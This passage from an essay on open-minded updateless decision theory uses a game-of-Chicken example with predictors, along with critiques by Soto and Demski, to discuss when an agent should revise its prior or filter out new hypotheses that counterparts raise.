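| A wiser self at time 0 would endorse the change | Whatever improves her plan | Nothing, if she knows what a wiser self would think | It changes her idea of what is wise |

The first filter blocks every dare, because a counterpart caused it, so Alice drives on and gets −2. A finer version would block only what the counterpart did in order to change her mind. This is the right distinction, since a normal predictor dares only because of how she will react, while a crazy one would have dared anyway. But Alice can't tell from the dare itself why the counterpart made it, so she would again need something like the camera.

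The cause of an awareness event may also be hard to identify. In a 2024 critique of updatelessness that bears on all these filters, Martín Soto points out that an agent can learn about a rival's strategy just by thinking about the rival's incentives. A predictor could commit to daring and wait for Alice to work out that predictors like it exist. She would feel she had discovered this herself, and a filter meant to block outside influence would let it through.

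A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests something close to the second filter. Demski's essay includes a version of Counterfactual Mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The reader wonders whether the agent should stop paying on the day it would have found out the digit if Omega had never appeared. Similarly, Alice could add crazy predictors to her prior on the day she would have thought of them unaided. Until then, a predictor would gain nothing by mentioning them.

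If crazy predictors are real and p is 0.2, she loses an extra 1 per encounter while she waits. By the time she works out how long to wait, she has already heard the idea, so it may seem more obvious than it was. The filter also tests only whether a possibility is easy to think of, not whether it is true. She might well have imagined a driver with explosives by herself, even on a road with no such drivers.

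The third filter's usefulness depends on what the disinterested party confirms. If it confirms whether crazy predictors exist, Alice can ignore invented types, which saves her 1 per encounter on a road where every predictor is normal. But where crazy predictors do exist, the confirmation applies equally to dares from both types. If the party confirms whether this particular predictor is crazy, it serves the same function as the camera, and the same error rates determine whether it helps.

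Confirming a claim doesn't reveal what it leaves out either. If Alice asks an honest bystander whether some predictors dare whatever she does, it will say yes and may have no reason to mention the bluffers that turn aside at the last moment. She would do better to ask what kinds of predictor there are, but the bystander can tell her only about the kinds it has thought of.

Requiring an event to pass two filters can leave her worse off than requiring one. Suppose each filter passes 95 per cent of genuine events and 80 per cent of adversarial ones, and that their errors are independent. At p = 0.2, one filter alone is worth −0.29. The two together pass about 90 per cent of genuine events and 64 per cent of adversarial ones, which is worth −0.38, no better than random yielding. The first filter already deterred normal predictors, so the second only blocks more genuine events.

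Another reader of the essay suggests ignoring strange hypotheses because thinking about them uses computing power that would be better used on more probable ones. This could keep out much of the nonsense that nobody is promoting. But a counterpart can do the thinking for Alice by presenting its hypothesis with the payoffs already worked out.

### Soto's argument against a general rule

Soto argues that no rule can separate safe from unsafe information for every agent. Learning helps an agent respond well to its situation, but if its action depends on what it learns about a rival, the rival can influence that action. For example, if Alice adapts to the predictor's move in a game of Chicken, she avoids crashes but encourages the predictor to dare.

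Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use, because the same problem returns in the procedure for deciding. If the procedure depends on all the information, the rival can influence it too, and otherwise the agent has decided in ignorance what it will use.

Alice's filter has a problem whether or not it takes account of what a new hypothesis says. If it does, a predictor that foresees which hypotheses will pass can pick one of those. If she instead fixes the filter at time 0 without regard to content, she relies on a prior that left out crazy predictors, and that omission was her reason for being open-minded.

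The argument doesn't rule out every useful filter. With the camera, Alice's action depends on information about the predictor, but the predictor can't control or foresee the report, so it can't exploit the dependence. She could also approve this policy from time 0. Soto accepts that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on later information when its prior favours doing so. But the agent has to judge this in advance, and may judge wrongly.

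Yudkowsky objects, in a comment on Soto's critique, that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that the agent need not fear information, but replies that its past self still had to choose which responses to allow. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and two agents may still end up in conflict even if each has done well by its own standards.

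Soto has also pointed out that if Alice might learn three things, she can commit to ignoring any combination of them, which gives her 2³ = 8 possible commitments. With twenty things to learn, she has over a million. Many of these can't be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, ignoring only the first item is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the second. If there are infinitely many things to learn, there are more combinations than computer programs, so most of them can't be expressed by any finite rule.

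Alice can't list everything she might learn, because she hasn't conceived of much of it, so she has to adopt a program that sorts news as it arrives. Soto's examples range from a program that rejects anything containing the word "dare" to one that runs a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each item. Alice can easily foresee what the first will do, but so can a predictor, which will use a different word. The second is harder to fool with wording, but the copy may fall for a bad argument as Alice would have, and separating it from the rest of her mind doesn't protect her if she acts on its verdict.

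Several people have suggested that whether an agent may change a commitment should depend on the kind of information it receives. One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would have an agent keep to its prior about physics but learn freely about logic. For Alice, this resembles what EA-OMU already does when she sets aside the dare and keeps the idea it gave her. It wouldn't protect her from a counterpart that manipulates her through ideas, because she would still learn from any argument or hypothesis the counterpart could put into words. In reply to a similar suggestion, Soto says that the line between the two kinds of information isn't sharp, and doubts that all agents would refrain from exploiting those that learn about logic.

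Clifton replied to Soto that EA-OMU can itself recommend stopping when an agent has specific reasons to expect harm from further revision. Alice can use this to justify a filter, and her reasons need not concern the particular hypothesis. If most of the possibilities that predictors have described to her turned out not to exist, she has grounds to discount the next one before hearing it.

### Learning late

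Demski is more worried about agents that block too much. In one of the essay's thought experiments, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week, provided the agent would have paid. An updateless agent whose payoffs simply add up pays forever, because the bargain looks as good in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski suspects that many people would eventually feel foolish paying for a world that never existed.

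*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes the alternative with a property called Eventual Learning. At each time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it would have if it had updated on everything up to an earlier time f(t). Since f(t) grows without limit, the agent eventually updates on every observation and stops paying Omega. Demski uses the property mainly to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn, and doesn't claim that every rational agent must have it.

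A similar delay could filter awareness events. Suppose Alice lets a new possibility change her policy only after ten more encounters. A normal predictor that she will never meet again then has no reason to make her aware of anything, because she will still dare against it. If p is 0.2 and she can't randomize, she loses 10 in total by delaying instead of yielding at once. But the delay also gives her time to find out whether crazy predictors exist, and the encounters themselves provide some evidence, since only crazy predictors dare against her during the delay.

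Suppose she expects 100 encounters in all, and the delay gives her enough time to discover whether the hypothesis was invented. By not yielding, she saves 100 if it was and loses 10 if it wasn't. The delay is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that it was invented is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It is less useful if she can't find out, or if the predictor that told her is acting on behalf of others she will meet later.

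Demski's idea of a bargain among hypotheses would have the agent pay Omega only some of the time, as a compromise between the two outcomes of the toss. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. The agent could choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two outcomes, as in Nash's bargaining solution. It would then pay twice, because the product is 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, compared with 6,100,000 if it pays three times and zero if it pays every time.

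### A prior the agent doesn't yet trust

The essay's main argument for revising a prior concerns a hypothetical AI whose designers know exactly what humans value and have a working updateless decision procedure, but still have to choose the prior. They want to use the human prior but have narrowed it down to two candidates, and only the AI will be able to tell which is right. The wrong candidate would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one, and an even mixture of the two would also be catastrophic. The designers should therefore want the AI to discard the wrong candidate when it finds out which one that is.

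*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that people, too, are still working out which prior to endorse, so they shouldn't be updateless about that either. This supports letting Alice change her commitment when she discovers something about how to set p, as well as when she discovers a new type of predictor.

A reader, cousin_it, asks why the AI would need to revise its prior. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would show which is which. An ordinary updateless agent already plans to do the computation and open the right envelope, or to leave both shut if it has no time. Because it chose this plan using its existing prior, it can learn the answer without changing that prior.

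In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski says that relying on an agent's prior to favor learning works only for well-behaved hypotheses. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to a world where only rainbows have value and one where only puppies do. It can produce 100 units of value by making rainbows in the first world or 90 by making puppies in the second. If it learns which world it is in before choosing, it averages 95 units. Always making rainbows averages 50 and always making puppies averages 45, so learning is the best of the three policies under its prior.

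But suppose each hypothesis also counts what the AI would make in the other world, at full value. Making rainbows everywhere then averages 100, while adapting still averages 95. The AI makes rainbows even after it learns it lives in the puppy world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and thinks a broad prior will contain some that are hard to exclude. So an agent can't rely on its original prior to determine when it should learn.

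Demski wants a condition for when an agent should update and when it should stay updateless. His best guess is that this depends on whether the agent is still uncertain which beliefs it ought to endorse. This is suggestive, but it doesn't yet give Alice a test, because she becomes uncertain which prior to endorse whenever a counterpart gives her a plausible new argument, whether or not the argument is good.

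Soto and Demski also disagree about what a solution could look like. Demski argues that an agent facing many decisions can learn for some and stay updateless for others. Soto answers that the agent still has to choose between the two for each decision, and that no theory could give the right answer for every prior and environment. Soto expects more from informal work on the situations people actually face. Demski replies that theories always begin with simplifying assumptions, and that their main insights often survive when researchers make those assumptions more realistic.

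The camera example supports Soto on one point. The middling camera helps Alice and the lax one harms her, but she can't tell which she has without knowing how often it errs on her road. Still, the limit of 0.9 came from a calculation that works on any road with these payoffs. Alice can learn from this kind of theory which quantities she needs, even if she has to estimate them case by case.

### Progress in reflection and manipulation

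The fourth filter in the table allows a change if a wiser version of the agent at time 0 would have endorsed it. EA-OMU already applies this test to new possibilities. A broader proposal, called "really open-minded updatelessness", draws on a suggestion of Clifton's. The agent would revise its plan after any improvement in its thinking that a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse, including changes to its theory of knowledge or its idea of what makes a decision good.

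The proposal is meant to prevent an agent from locking in naive philosophy. Suppose an AI commits to doing what a maximally wise version of itself at time 0 would have wanted, and defines "maximally wise" using its current hypotheses and its current principles for setting priors. If it later decides that Bayesian reasoning was a mistake and stops thinking in terms of priors, its commitment will still require it to act on the best prior.

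A looser definition of wisdom avoids this, but it gives counterparts more to manipulate. Suppose a predictor argues that the principle of indifference is the only unbiased way to set a prior. If Alice is convinced, she sets p at 1/2 and yields if she can't randomize. She can ask whether a wiser self would have accepted the argument, but she has to imagine that self using standards the argument may already have changed. If she insists on her old standards, she risks locking in a mistake. This is Soto's dilemma applied to standards of reasoning instead of information.

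Nobody has specified what separates progress in reflection from manipulation or arbitrary drift. No real agent can have full information, so using it as a standard would require specifying which information matters most. Agreement among careful thinkers isn't a reliable standard, because equally informed people sometimes regard each other's views as confused.

Alice could partly protect herself by checking whether her conclusion depends on the order in which she hears two arguments, as it does if one order leaves her indifferent and the other leads her to favor simple hypotheses. She could also look for the best reply that somebody who wants her to dare could give. These checks would catch a counterpart that relies on timing or on her not having heard the other side, but not one that had found an argument she would accept in any order. She also shouldn't reject an argument merely because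 a counterpart benefits from it.

Macé and colleagues also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. Such open-mindedness would give a counterpart another way to influence Alice. If the counterpart persuaded her that backing down was only half as bad as she had thought, yielding would be worth −0.5. If she didn't randomize, she would then yield whenever p was above 1/20 instead of 1/10, even though her beliefs about predictors hadn't changed.

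### When should an open-minded agent become closed-minded?

If Alice can't find a good enough filter, she might prefer to stop revising altogether. She would need at least one of the reasons that Macé and colleagues give, which are the computation that revising requires, the risk of acquiring beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, and an environment that responds differently to closed-minded agents. None of these is enough by itself, so she still has to compare what she would gain and lose by revising. The following figures are again not from the literature. At p = 0.2, an Alice who can't randomize gains 1 per encounter by revising, so she should close her mind to save effort only if that effort is worth more than 1 to her. She loses much less by closing her mind if her default policy is good. For example, if she has been yielding at random from the start, revising gains her nothing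 at p = 0.2, because her policy is already the best one available.

The risk of unwanted beliefs includes the risk of manipulation. Suppose every revision leads Alice to yield. If the revision is sound, p is 0.2 and she gains 1 per encounter. If a predictor tricked her into it, there are no crazy predictors and she loses 1 per encounter. Closed-mindedness is better if she expects more than half of her revisions to result from tricks. A filter that blocks mostly tricks could bring that share below half and make open-mindedness worthwhile.

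The environment's response can matter. Suppose p is 0.05 and every normal predictor can foresee a closed-minded policy because it is simple, but a tenth of them wrongly expect an open-minded Alice to yield. If she is closed-minded and always dares, she gets −0.5. If she is open-minded, 14.5 per cent of all predictors dare against her whatever she does. Always daring would then get her −1.45, so without randomizing she does better to yield and get −1. Because −0.5 is better than −1, by her own criterion she should have become closed-minded before the predictors made their forecasts.

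To decide this at time 0, Alice would have to predict what she will believe after thinking of things she hasn't yet thought of. Macé and colleagues say their framework would need to be extended to handle this. Without that extension, she can use only rough evidence, such as how her earlier revisions turned out.

In related work, researchers study when an agent that could change how it makes decisions would choose not to. They say that such an agent, or a property it preserves, "tiles". Earlier researchers studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and ran into Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are reliable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that instead maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

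In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader argues that an updateless agent may not want its later self to decide in the same way. A human deciding how to program an AI probably reasons like other humans, whereas the AI, deciding a thousand years later, may reason more like other advanced AIs. The human might therefore want to settle some choices in advance. Demski responds that a tiling result would have to assume that the environment reacts only to an agent's policy and not to the reasoning behind it. That assumption fails if predictors treat an agent differently because it is open-minded, so a result that depends on it can't show whether the agent should stay open-minded.
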